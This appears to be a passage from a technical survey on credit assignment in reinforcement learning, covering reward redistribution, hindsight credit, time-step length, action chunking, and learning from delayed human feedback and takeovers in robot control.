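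The new method scored 6,227 on Humanoid, compared with 4,920 for the 2024 algorithm. Without reward scaling, the new method scored 5,534 and the 2024 algorithm scored 1,011. Without normalized observations, the new method's score fell to 718. Each of its updates required less than a hundredth of the computation of an update in SAC, a replay-based method. Sharifnassab and colleagues also added a value estimate at time limits to approximate a continuing task, although the simulator still reset the robot.

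Streaming updates can also adapt a policy that has already learned its task. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot in the usual way to walk to a goal, then switched to streaming updates. After 500,000 steps, they disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals. Streaming learning raised the success rate by up to 90% over the original policy. In object-handling tasks, the robot recovered less in complex settings and its performance declined over time. The robots received dense rewards, including one for distance to the goal, so these results provide little evidence about assigning credit over long delays.

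### Redistributing a delayed reward

A trace gives more credit to recent steps even when they had nothing to do with the outcome. Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead trained a sequence model to predict an episode's total return from the steps so far. Each step then receives a reward equal to the change in the prediction. Suppose a caller rates a call when it ends, and the predicted ratings after its five events are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The redistributed rewards are 4, 0, −2, 0 and −1. They add up to the actual rating of 1, and the third event gets most of the blame, however long ago it happened.

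This redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode. Ideally, it also removes the delay completely, so the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every step. The algorithm can then compare actions by the average reward that immediately follows them. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD learning with traces. Adding it to PPO also raised scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

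RUDDER's rewards resemble TD errors, since δ is also the difference between two successive predictions when there is no discount or intermediate reward. But a TD value network learns partly from its own next estimate, whereas RUDDER's model learns from returns that are already known. This avoids bootstrapping errors but requires completed episodes. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes an implementation in which the sequence model starts training only after more than 256 episodes with at least two different returns, and then updates once every 25 episodes.

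A designer could treat each call to a voice assistant as an episode, but a warehouse robot that never stops has no final return to predict. The robot's designer could cut the stream into windows and train the model to predict each window's rewards plus a value estimate for what follows, though the estimate would bring back some of the bootstrapping error.

Another problem for RUDDER is explaining away. A late state often contains enough information to predict the return by itself, so the model can predict it without using the action that caused the return. In the voice assistant example, the irritated "forget it" predicts a bad rating so well that a model might assign no blame to the long silence. The implementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* feeds the model changes between states instead of the states themselves, which makes it harder to rely on the last state alone.

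### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, also object to using time as a proxy for relevance. Their method compares the policy's probability of choosing an action, π(a | s), with the probability that the agent had chosen it once the outcome is known, h(a | s, outcome). By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

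A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to wait or speak in a given state, and complaints follow 30% of waits and 10% of decisions to speak. The overall complaint rate is then 20%. The assistant waited in 75% of the cases with a complaint and spoke in 25%. Dividing these by the original 50% probabilities gives ratios of 1.5 for waiting and 0.5 for speaking. If a complaint has a reward of −1, the method multiplies that reward by the ratio minus 1, which gives −0.5 for waiting and +0.5 for speaking. Multiplying by the 20% complaint rate gives advantages of −0.1 and +0.1, ignoring discounting.

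Each complaint therefore provides information about both actions, including the one the assistant did not take. Rewards that an action did not affect do not count toward its credit, even if they arrived immediately afterward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a long detour to a state it could have reached directly. A trace would credit the detour, while the hindsight ratio gives more credit to the direct action, because that action is more likely once we know the agent reached that state.

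One version of the method uses the total return as the outcome and needs a completed episode. The other uses later states and can work on a stretch of any fixed length, with a value estimate at the end, so a designer could apply it to successive windows of a stream. Consequences that arrive after a window closes then affect the action's credit only through that value estimate. The method has no trace that fades over time, but the discount factor still makes later rewards count for less.

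As *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out, the hindsight probabilities are usually unknown and have to be estimated. The usual method is to train a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given the state and what came later. Small classifier errors can change the ratio a lot. If the policy chooses an irrelevant action 1% of the time and the classifier estimates 3%, the ratio is 3 instead of 1. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) adds that an algorithm often has only a single observed run, although the same behavior could have turned out differently. Even so, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) and *TreeHCA* (2026) have extended the approach to language agents.

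### The limits of reaching back

An action that predicts an outcome did not necessarily cause it. Suppose an assistant speaks louder on noisy lines, and noisy lines lead to complaints. If the hindsight classifier's input leaves out the noise, loud speech will appear to cause complaints even if it prevents some. The ratio measures a causal effect when the state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, because the policy's remaining randomness then works like a randomized experiment. States built from sensor readings and short histories often leave out some of those influences.

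RUDDER can also assign credit to coincidences. When an angry caller first speaks, the predicted rating drops, and whatever the assistant did at that moment receives the negative reward. Over many calls, this should average out if the assistant's choice was unrelated to the caller's mood. But an agent acting in one long stream may face a particular situation only once.

Long delays make credit hard to assign even when the causes are clear. At 80 milliseconds per step, an hour contains 45,000 steps. For a trace to keep 10% of an action's weight after an hour, γλ would have to be about 0.99995. Each TD error would then be spread over roughly the last 20,000 steps, with almost equal weight on neighboring steps, which would do little to identify the ones that mattered.

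Recurrent sequence models such as RUDDER's can learn to connect events that are far apart in time, but they normally train by backpropagation through time. This method stores the network's computations at every step and works back through them, so the memory and computation required grow with the time between events. An approximation called eligibility propagation uses a fixed amount of memory and computation per step, but its eligibility traces also fade over time.

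In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for agents that learn throughout one uninterrupted lifetime. Eligibility traces fit that setting best because they work online and take little compute, but they carry credit back only a short way. RUDDER and hindsight credit assignment both relied on episodes in their published formulations or tests. Temporal value transport, which uses attention over stored memories to pass value back to earlier events, did too. Without episodes, nothing marks when an outcome is complete or how far back its credit should go, so the agent has to infer both.

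A longer memory does not solve this by itself. Meinert and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Ni and colleagues in which transformers, the architecture behind most language models, improved long-term memory but not long-range credit assignment. So a robot could have a record of pushing the cup away and still not learn to stop.

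## Time steps and action chunks in robot control

The number of steps over which credit must be assigned depends on how often a robot acts. If a robot pushes a cup away and fails a task ten seconds later, the push came 100 steps before the failure at 10 steps per second, or 500 steps before it at 50 steps per second. A designer can reduce the number of decisions in between by using longer time steps, repeating each action for several steps, or having the policy choose several actions at once, but all of these make the robot slower to react.

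### Horizons in seconds

By a common rule of thumb, an agent's horizon, or how far into the future it looks when choosing actions, is about 1 / (1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 10 steps per second but only 2 seconds at 50 steps per second.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, correct for this by fixing a discount factor per second and deriving the discount factor per step from it:

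γ(step) = γ(second)^δ

Here δ is the length of a step in seconds. A factor of 0.99 at 10 steps per second is about 0.904 per second. At 50 steps per second, the same per-second factor gives 0.998 per step, which restores the 10-second horizon. They also multiply each reward by δ, because otherwise a robot that earns a steady reward would collect five times as much per second by acting five times as often. This correction suits rewards that build up over time, such as a reward for forward speed. A one-off penalty for dropping a cup doesn't need it, since the cup falls once however short the steps are.

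Time steps in real control loops sometimes vary in length. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual return gives the next reward full weight, even though it arrives at the end of the step. If all steps have the same length, this only multiplies every return by the same constant. If lengths vary, it distorts comparisons between returns. With a discount factor of 0.25 per second, a reward that arrives after a one-second communication failure should have a weight of 0.25, but the usual return gives it a weight of 1. They simulated a motor-control task with irregular steps and occasional one-second gaps. Discounting each reward by the time elapsed never hurt a well-tuned policy gradient learner, and it helped more when steps were longer.

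### The shrinking advantage of a single action

Correcting the discount factor leaves another problem. Suppose a robot's current state is worth 10, and steering the wrong way costs 1 unit of reward per second. If the robot steers the wrong way for one step and then acts well, it loses 0.1 with steps of 100 milliseconds, 0.02 with steps of 20 milliseconds and 0.001 with steps of 1 millisecond. In the last case the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 9.999. Tallec and colleagues prove the general result, assuming that values change smoothly from state to state:

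Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. The values of different actions in the same state differ by O(δ), meaning that the difference shrinks in proportion to the step length δ. As the step length approaches zero, the actions' values become equal, so Q contains no information about which action to choose.

Q-learning fails well before that limit, because estimation errors only need to exceed the gap between the actions' values. In the example with 1-millisecond steps, an error of 0.1% of the state's value is ten times the gap. Reward centering would remove a constant that all states share, but it would not widen the gap.

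The remedy builds on a 1994 proposal by Leemon Baird. The algorithm learns the value of the state and a rescaled advantage separately:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δ

In the example, the wrong action has a rescaled advantage of −1 at every step length δ. The algorithm also fixes the advantage of the policy's preferred action at zero and makes the learning rates proportional to δ. As steps get shorter, learning rates that shrink more slowly than δ can make the parameters diverge almost immediately, while rates that shrink faster leave the parameters at their starting values.

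Exploration also has to change when time steps are very short. A common method takes a random action with a small probability at each step, but these random actions then average out, and the robot follows an almost predictable path. Tallec and colleagues instead use noise that drifts gradually, so a random push in one direction lasts long enough to take the robot somewhere new.

They compared the resulting algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, with DDPG on simulated control tasks at several step lengths. The new algorithm performed reasonably at every step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and the four-legged Ant. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and HalfCheetah and less consistent on the pendulum. DDPG also had the corrected discount factor, so short-sightedness cannot explain its decline. Results on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, were too noisy to interpret. On HalfCheetah,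 the new algorithm's performance still varied with step length, possibly because that robot can settle into walking on its head or back, which makes values jump between similar states.

Policy gradient methods don't choose actions by ranking their Q-values, but short steps harm them too. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that in an environment with enough randomness, the variance of the basic policy gradient estimate is at least

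T · c / (δ · σ²)

T is the length of the episode in seconds, c is the least variance that the environment adds to the return, and σ² is the smallest variance in the policy's action noise. Halving the step length doubles this minimum. Short steps also limit exploration. For example, if a robot moves at a fixed speed and picks a new random direction at each step, going from 10 to 50 steps per second more than halves how far it typically gets from its starting point in a given time.

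### Repeating actions

The simplest way to make fewer decisions is to hold each action for d steps before observing again. Researchers call this frame-skipping because it became common in video games. The original DQN agent for Atari chose an action only every fourth frame, mainly to save computation. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) describes later experiments which found that much longer skips could improve scores. In some games the best skips were as long as 180 frames, or about three seconds of play.

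To explain how acting less often can help, they define a task's price of inertia as the largest loss from repeating an action once:

Δ = max over s, a of [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterward, and Q*(s, a, a) is the value of taking it twice first. The price is low for a car on a straight road and high for one at the edge of a cliff. The best policy that has to repeat every action d times loses at most

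Δ · (1 − γ^(d−1)) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^d))

compared with the best policy that can act at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a price of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.75 for d = 4 and 0.90 for d = 10. There are specially constructed tasks that reach this bound, but the loss is usually smaller.

However, an agent that repeats each action for d steps makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to act on a wrong value estimate. The bound on the damage from these errors is proportional to γ^d / (1 − γ^d), which, for γ = 0.99, falls from 99 at d = 1 to 24 at d = 4. Repeating actions is therefore most useful when one repetition loses little reward and the value estimates are poor. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested this in a small grid containing pits. The best achievable performance fell as d rose, but an agent with deliberately crude value estimates learned its best policies with d above 1.

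A lower discount factor also shortens the horizon, so experiments on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a set height, tested whether it could replace skipping. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.99 without skipping shortened the average attempt by about 12 steps, to 95.6. Keeping γ at 1 and repeating each action five times worked better, and the best combination was three repetitions with γ = 0.999. Unlike a lower discount factor, skipping leaves the objective unchanged, but it limits the policies available.

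Skipping made a larger difference in a simulated soccer game, where a defender made about 100 decisions per episode and got one reward at the end. Without skipping, the defender learned to play only modestly better than random. When it repeated each action 32 times, it outperformed a defender from the team that won the RoboCup competition in 2010 and 2012.

Something unexpected may happen while a robot is repeating an action. Park and colleagues address this by having the policy choose both an action and a region around the current state. The robot repeats the action until its state leaves that region, so a sudden shove ends the repetition immediately. On eight simulated robots, this method was mostly insensitive to step length. With or without random disturbances, it also outperformed Deep Advantage Updating and a method that fixed each action's duration in advance. The robot makes fewer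 decisions but still has to observe its state at every step.

### Action chunks as longer decisions

An action chunk can contain different actions, such as lowering the gripper and then closing it. It is a simple case of an option, the standard reinforcement learning term for a multi-step decision with its own rules for starting, acting and stopping. A robot can usually observe and react while following an option, but it executes a chunk without checking the state.

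To learn the value of a chunk of h actions, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards within the chunk and the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s(t), chunk) ← R(t+1) + γ · R(t+2) + … + γ^(h−1) · R(t+h) + γ^h · Q(s(t+h), next chunk)

Suppose a five-action chunk earns a reward of 1 on its fourth step, the next chunk is worth 10, and γ = 0.99. The target is 0.99³ × 1 + 0.99⁵ × 10 = 10.48. Each update carries credit back five steps, so information about a reward 100 steps away can reach the start after 20 successive updates, instead of the 100 needed with one-step updates.

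An algorithm could use the same sum to update the value of the first action alone. This is an ordinary multi-step return, and it is biased when the data come from an older policy. Suppose a robot once reached correctly for a cup and then fumbled it over the next four steps. A multi-step return lowers the estimated value of the reach because of the fumble, even if the current policy would no longer fumble. A chunk's value avoids this bias because it is assigned to the whole recorded sequence, but it doesn't show which of the five actions caused the fumble.

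If a cup starts to slip after the second action in a chunk of five, the robot has to carry out the remaining three before it can respond. At 20 steps per second, this takes 150 milliseconds. With a chunk of 50 actions, the delay could be more than two seconds.

Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, built these updates into a method called Q-chunking. A generative model first learns to reproduce five-action chunks from recorded behavior. At each decision point the model generates several chunks, and the robot executes the one with the highest estimated value. Since every chunk comes from this model, the robot's behavior stays fairly close to the recordings. Training runs for a million steps on recorded data and another million with practice in a simulator.

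Q-chunking averaged a success rate of 86% across 25 simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 63% for the same method with single actions. On the three-cube tasks, the rates were 64% and 23%. Li and colleagues also varied the chunk length on these tasks, using a closely related version of the method. Performance improved up to a length of 10. With chunks of 25, the robot learned faster at first but ended up worse, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. They suspect that very long chunks either make the robot too slow to react or are too hard for the policy to learn, but the test could not distinguish between these explanations.

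Early in training, the single-action robot often paused, especially while lowering its gripper toward a cube. The robot with chunks paused less and reached a wider range of positions in its first 1,000 steps. To measure this, Li and colleagues recorded how far the gripper moved every five steps, and it moved farther with chunks throughout training. A faster arm would also cover more distance, but the plotted paths do show fewer pauses.

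### Choosing the length of each chunk

The best chunk length can change within a task. An arm moving through open space can safely run a long chunk, but it needs to react quickly once it touches something. Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained value networks for several chunk lengths and had the robot choose a length at each decision point.

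The obvious rule is to choose the length with the highest estimated value, but in their tests this rule always chose a single action. When rewards are rare, the value of a k-step chunk is roughly γ^k times the value of the state where it ends. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.99 for one step and 0.85 for 16 steps. If the estimates were exact, the state's value would rise as the robot approached its goal, which would offset the factor. Far from a reward, however, estimates may barely change from one state to the next, and the shortest chunk wins by default. The replacement rule compares each chunk with others of the same length:

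score = (Q_k(s, chunk) − V_k(s)) / γ^k

V_k(s) is a learned baseline for k-step chunks starting in state s. The method then rescales the scores within each chunk length, so that it doesn't favor a length just because its scores vary more.

With this rule, the average success rate on the 25 object-handling tasks was 96%, compared with 86% for Q-chunking. Part of the gain came from training value networks for several lengths, which helped even when the robot used a fixed length. Choosing the length at each state improved results further.

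In *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), a robot plans one chunk of up to ten actions, and a single network estimates the value of stopping after each one. All the options begin with the same actions, so any difference in value comes from when the robot makes its next decision. Continuing is better when the next planned action is worth more than a newly chosen one.

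A fresh choice uses newer information but can still be worse, because these policies draw their actions at random, and drawing a new one at every step can make the robot jitter. The value estimates in this method reflect the policy that will make the next choice, including its randomness, which may be why comparing values directly works here when it failed for Gireesh and colleagues.

Shin and colleagues compare single actions, fixed chunks and adaptive chunks in a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross. A robot choosing single actions moved back and forth near the start. With fixed chunks of five actions, it made progress but took corners inefficiently and ran out of time. With adaptive chunks, it used short chunks at corners and long ones on straight stretches, and reached the goal. These were individual runs, but over five tasks in the maze, the success rate was also higher with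 adaptive chunks (72%) than with fixed ones (47%). Single actions do not always lead to jitter, though. ReBRAC, a single-action method with a simpler type of policy, succeeded 99% of the time in the same maze.

Adaptive chunks raised success from 38% to 90% on a set of button puzzles and from 57% to 67% on the three-cube tasks. Choosing lengths at random did worse in every environment, so variety in chunk length does not explain the gains. Shin and colleagues also applied the method to GR00T N1.7, a large vision-language-action model. Its success rate rose from 59% to 71% on one simulated robot and from 45% to 72% on another. Training with fixed chunks of eight actions barely changed performance.

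Adapting the length does not always help. In the simulated soccer game, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues let the defender choose how long to repeat each action, and it did considerably worse than a defender that always repeated each action 32 times.

### Separating faster credit from better exploration

Chunk length affects how fast credit travels, how the robot explores and how well its policy can reproduce demonstrations. A test that varies only chunk length doesn't separate these effects, but some other comparisons can help.

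Li and colleagues tested the effect of faster credit alone by giving two single-action methods ordinary multi-step returns. Average success fell from 63% to 50% for one method and from 58% to 57% for the other, so faster credit of this kind cannot explain the gains from Q-chunking. The test does not completely isolate speed, because multi-step returns also introduce the bias that chunk values avoid.

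Another comparison added chunks to RLPD, a method that learns from recorded data but does not keep its policy close to the recorded behavior. The chunks let RLPD assign credit quickly without that bias and made its robot commit to sequences of actions, but its average success fell from 67% to 61%, and its success on the three-cube tasks fell from 41% to 11%. Choosing five actions at once gives a policy far more possibilities to search, and Q-chunking makes the search manageable by drawing its proposals from recorded behavior.

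The cleanest evidence on exploration comes from the soccer game. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found that a defender choosing actions at random prevented a goal in 10% of episodes without repetition and 15% when it repeated each action 128 times. The defender wasn't learning or imitating anyone, so neither faster credit assignment nor a better fit to demonstrations could have contributed to the improvement. The experiment tested repeated actions, and chunks of varied actions might explore differently.

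Q-chunking's results before and after practice also suggest that its main benefit came from learning through interaction. After training only on recorded data, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the single-action version. The gap grew to 23 percentage points during practice in the simulator. A better fit to the recordings may still have helped by giving the robot more useful behavior to practice, but on its own it made almost no difference to the average success rate.

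### Why chunks help imitation

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions from the robot's observations. It uses no rewards or exploration, so neither can explain any benefit from chunks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested three common explanations: chunks keep movements consistent over time, they reduce the number of decisions, and predicting several actions teaches the network more useful features.

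The main comparison was with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Like a policy that uses chunks, a delayed policy acts on old information, but it makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-action policy and never commits to a sequence. The table gives success rates in simulation, using the best delay or chunk length for each set of tasks. The last column shows a policy that picks a new delay at random at every step.

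| Tasks | Single action | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Libero-90 (90 varied tasks) | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Can | 84% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Square | 69% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Transport | 3% | 13% | 8% | 12% |
| Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunks, so the robot didn't need to commit to sequences of actions or make fewer decisions. Learning more useful features did not explain the difference either. Training a policy to predict 20 actions helped even when the robot executed only the first, but training directly with a delay gave about the same benefit.

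Earlier observations can help because human demonstrators pause. In one task, the demonstrator reached a drawer handle, stopped for several steps and then pulled. The scene looks nearly the same throughout the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot tell when to end it. An image from several steps earlier may show the arm still approaching, which indicates how long it has been at the handle. Across Libero-90, the best predictor of the demonstrator's action was the observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier.

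Pauses explain only part of the benefit of chunks, since chunks also helped on tasks where the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions well. Small errors gradually move a robot away from the situations in its training data. An earlier observation often precedes much of this drift, so the policy may predict better from it. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the robot's motion responds smoothly to its actions, chunks and delays have the same upper bound on how fast errors grow, much lower than the worst case for single actions.

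On the other four sets of tasks, a fixed delay performed worse than chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to an effect like that of an ensemble, a group of models that makes predictions together. A policy with ten-action chunks learns to predict from ten different delays and uses all of them as it runs. Picking among these delays at random nearly matched chunks in simulation, and it matched or exceeded them in three tasks on a real robot arm, such as taking bread out of a toaster. But averaging the same predictions, as many ensembles do, reached only 42% success on Tool Hang, so the ensemble explanation is incomplete. Training several chunk policies separately and combining them raised success on Transport from 13% to 42%.

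These experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps per second. At 50 to 60 steps per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, but performance improved significantly when the researchers treated each group of five actions as one. People update visually guided movements only about two to ten times per second. At the faster rate, one human decision can therefore span many recorded actions, and committing to a short sequence does improve imitation.

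## Live human feedback and its delay

A robot that acts ten times a second will take several more actions before someone watching can respond to one by pressing a button marked "bad". The training algorithm receives the time of the press, but has to infer which earlier actions the person was judging.

### Spreading one signal over recent steps

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person trains an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict the person's signal for each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the agent doesn't add up future signals. It therefore only has to assign credit within a short window before each press, rather than over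 the agent's whole history.

Within that window, TAMER uses a probability distribution over the person's delay. It assumes that each press is about a single step, and gives every recent step a share of credit equal to the probability that it was the target:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

Here f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds. Suppose steps last 0.1 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The density is then 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 per second, so each of the four steps inside the window gets 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 of the credit, and all other steps get none.

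Now suppose the person actually takes one second to respond. The robot bumps into a chair, starts backing away 0.4 seconds later, and receives the "bad" signal one second after the bump. The four credited steps are those from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after the bump, so the robot is penalized for backing away instead of for the bump. More feedback wouldn't help, since the same lag would select the wrong steps each time. The error would matter much less if the robot had kept pushing against the chair for the whole second, because the credited steps would then contain the same fault.

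A distribution with a longer tail offers some protection. *Interactively Shaping Agents* illustrates the method with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly, falls off gradually, and would give the bump about 4% of the credit. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies the same distribution to spoken feedback. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) uses a uniform distribution over delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds, which would include the bump but give it the same weight as each of 37 other steps.

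The two versions also use the weights differently. The original fits the weighted average of the predictions to the signal, so after a −1 the model could assign −4 to one of four equally weighted steps and 0 to the others. Deep TAMER pulls the prediction for every step in the window toward −1. It relies on the steps that didn't cause the criticism appearing elsewhere in the training data near praise or, less often, near no signal.

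Knox and Stone tested the original TAMER on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Actions came about every 150 milliseconds, and the feedback delay was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Over 20 attempts, agents trained by 19 people earned more total reward on average than two tuned versions of Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference method with eligibility traces. In Tetris, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could judge each action separately and TAMER didn't need to spread credit across actions.

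Ignoring delay can hurt learning, although the results above don't show how much the choice of delay distribution matters. In a maze task in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding feedback directly to the reward improved learning when the feedback arrived immediately, but when it was delayed, the agent did about as well as one that received no feedback.

Brain signals could shorten the delay. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of this approach, describes an electrical brain response that typically peaks within half a second of a person seeing an error. However, a classifier has to detect the response, and misclassifications add noise to the feedback.

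### Feedback as a comment on the current policy

TAMER treats a signal as a label for an action, so its meaning should not depend on how well the agent is doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. It behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, and in the third it always took the acceptable route. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

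The first step of the third round was identical for everyone. The average feedback on it was +9.8 from people who had previously seen bad behavior, −18.3 from those who had seen acceptable behavior, and −10.8 from those who had seen good behavior. So people tended to praise the same action when it improved on what they had seen before and criticize it when it did not.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that an action's advantage is a good model of live human feedback. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 if the agent almost always picks the worst action, and about −1 once it almost always picks the best. Praise for a good action should also fade as the agent adopts it, because an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

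The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, people who had seen the acceptable route twice should have rated it near zero on the third round, but they punished it. They may have been reacting to the dog's failure to improve.

COACH, the algorithm built on this idea, puts the person's signal f where a policy gradient method would put the advantage:

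e ← λ · e + ∇ log π(action taken d steps ago)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, e is an eligibility trace and d is a fixed allowance for reaction time. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, d was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. With λ = 0.95, a step's weight halves every 0.45 seconds. If the person took one second to respond, the step they meant would still have 29% of the weight of the most recent eligible step, but the eligible steps after it would have more.

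The trainer could also choose how far back a signal reached. Signals of +1 and −1 used the short trace, while a signal of +4 used a second trace with λ = 0.9999, whose weights take nearly four minutes to halve. In one exercise, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a +4 to reinforce the whole route. Afterward, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. Letting the trainer choose the credit window avoids having to infer it from the timing of a press, but the trainer has to know when to use the longer one.

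COACH learned five behaviors on the robot in under two minutes each, whereas TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the results show what the method can do with an expert, not with the public. The experiment also revealed a problem with treating feedback as a fixed label. The trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to move toward a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave one more reward for staying, but because it was smaller than the earlier total, it lowered the predicted reward for staying, and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

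### What the signal means and whether learning converges

A person might use feedback buttons to give an immediate reward, to say whether an action was the correct one, or to say whether it was better than usual. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyzes COACH and a variant, E-COACH, under all three meanings.

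Original COACH should converge with advantage feedback, but it can settle on a poor policy with the other two because it ignores the discount factor. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With γ = 0.5, going left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so going right is better at 10. COACH in effect adds the rewards without discounting, so it values left at 14 and goes left.

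E-COACH multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and doesn't let the trace decay. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three meanings, though possibly only to a local optimum. TAMER works when signals mark correct actions, but fails when they are immediate rewards because it accounts for only the next reward. In the example, TAMER would go right at any discount factor.

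The proof doesn't easily apply to a continuous stream of behavior. It assumes consistent feedback that arrives immediately, and the factor γ^t depends on when an episode starts. With γ = 0.99 and 33-millisecond steps, γ^t falls to about 0.00004 after 33 seconds, so learning nearly stops unless a new episode begins.

### When a person takes over

Someone supervising a robot can also take the controls. A takeover shows that something went wrong, but not when the problem began. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that reaction time alone makes it hard to intervene at the right moment.

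The simplest way to label a human takeover is to penalize only the step just before it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives that step a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then trains the robot with ordinary reinforcement learning. As with any delayed penalty, the value estimates for the steps leading up to it also fall. If similar situations sometimes end without a takeover, the algorithm can learn which earlier action made the difference, even though nobody labeled that action.

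Training a robot to avoid human takeovers doesn't require the person to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver learns to brake late, while a car that tries to avoid takeovers learns to stay out of that situation. In a simulated walking task where 100 is a near-optimal score, the expert who gave the corrections scored only about 20. RLIF, which learns to avoid takeovers, scored 103, and a method that imitated the corrections scored 12.

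However, the timing of takeovers has to be informative. RLIF averaged 78 on a pen-turning task when the simulated expert intervened because its own action was better than the robot's, but 35 when it intervened at random. This expert reacted immediately, so the comparison doesn't test human delay. With a real person intervening, a robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to insert a tightly fitting peg with a 100% success rate, which shows that the method can tolerate at least one operator's lag.

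Other methods label a longer stretch. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a method that treats the robot's actions shortly before a human takeover as low-quality examples. The policy imitates recorded actions, but training gives human corrections a high weight and the steps that led up to them a low one. This keeps the robot from copying its mistakes, although any good actions in the same stretch also lose weight.

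*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a failure detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches, and leaves part of the time before an operator takes over unlabeled. If the operator takes over at 60 seconds, the "mistake" label starts at 58.5 seconds, to allow for a late reaction. The detector isn't trained on the period from 55 to 58.5 seconds, because the robot may already have gone wrong by then. Earlier frames count as good unless they belong to another mistake.

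Adding these labels to a smaller set of hand-marked mistakes raised the share of takeovers that the detector anticipated from 35% to 95%, with false alarms held at 5% of frames. The median warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover, up from 1.2 seconds. The test also used takeovers as the correct answers, so it measures how well the detector predicts takeovers rather than mistakes. Sa and colleagues report that its predictions still lag the true failure by several seconds. If the same lag applies to these mistakes, many of them began well before the 1.5 seconds that the label allows between mistake and takeover.

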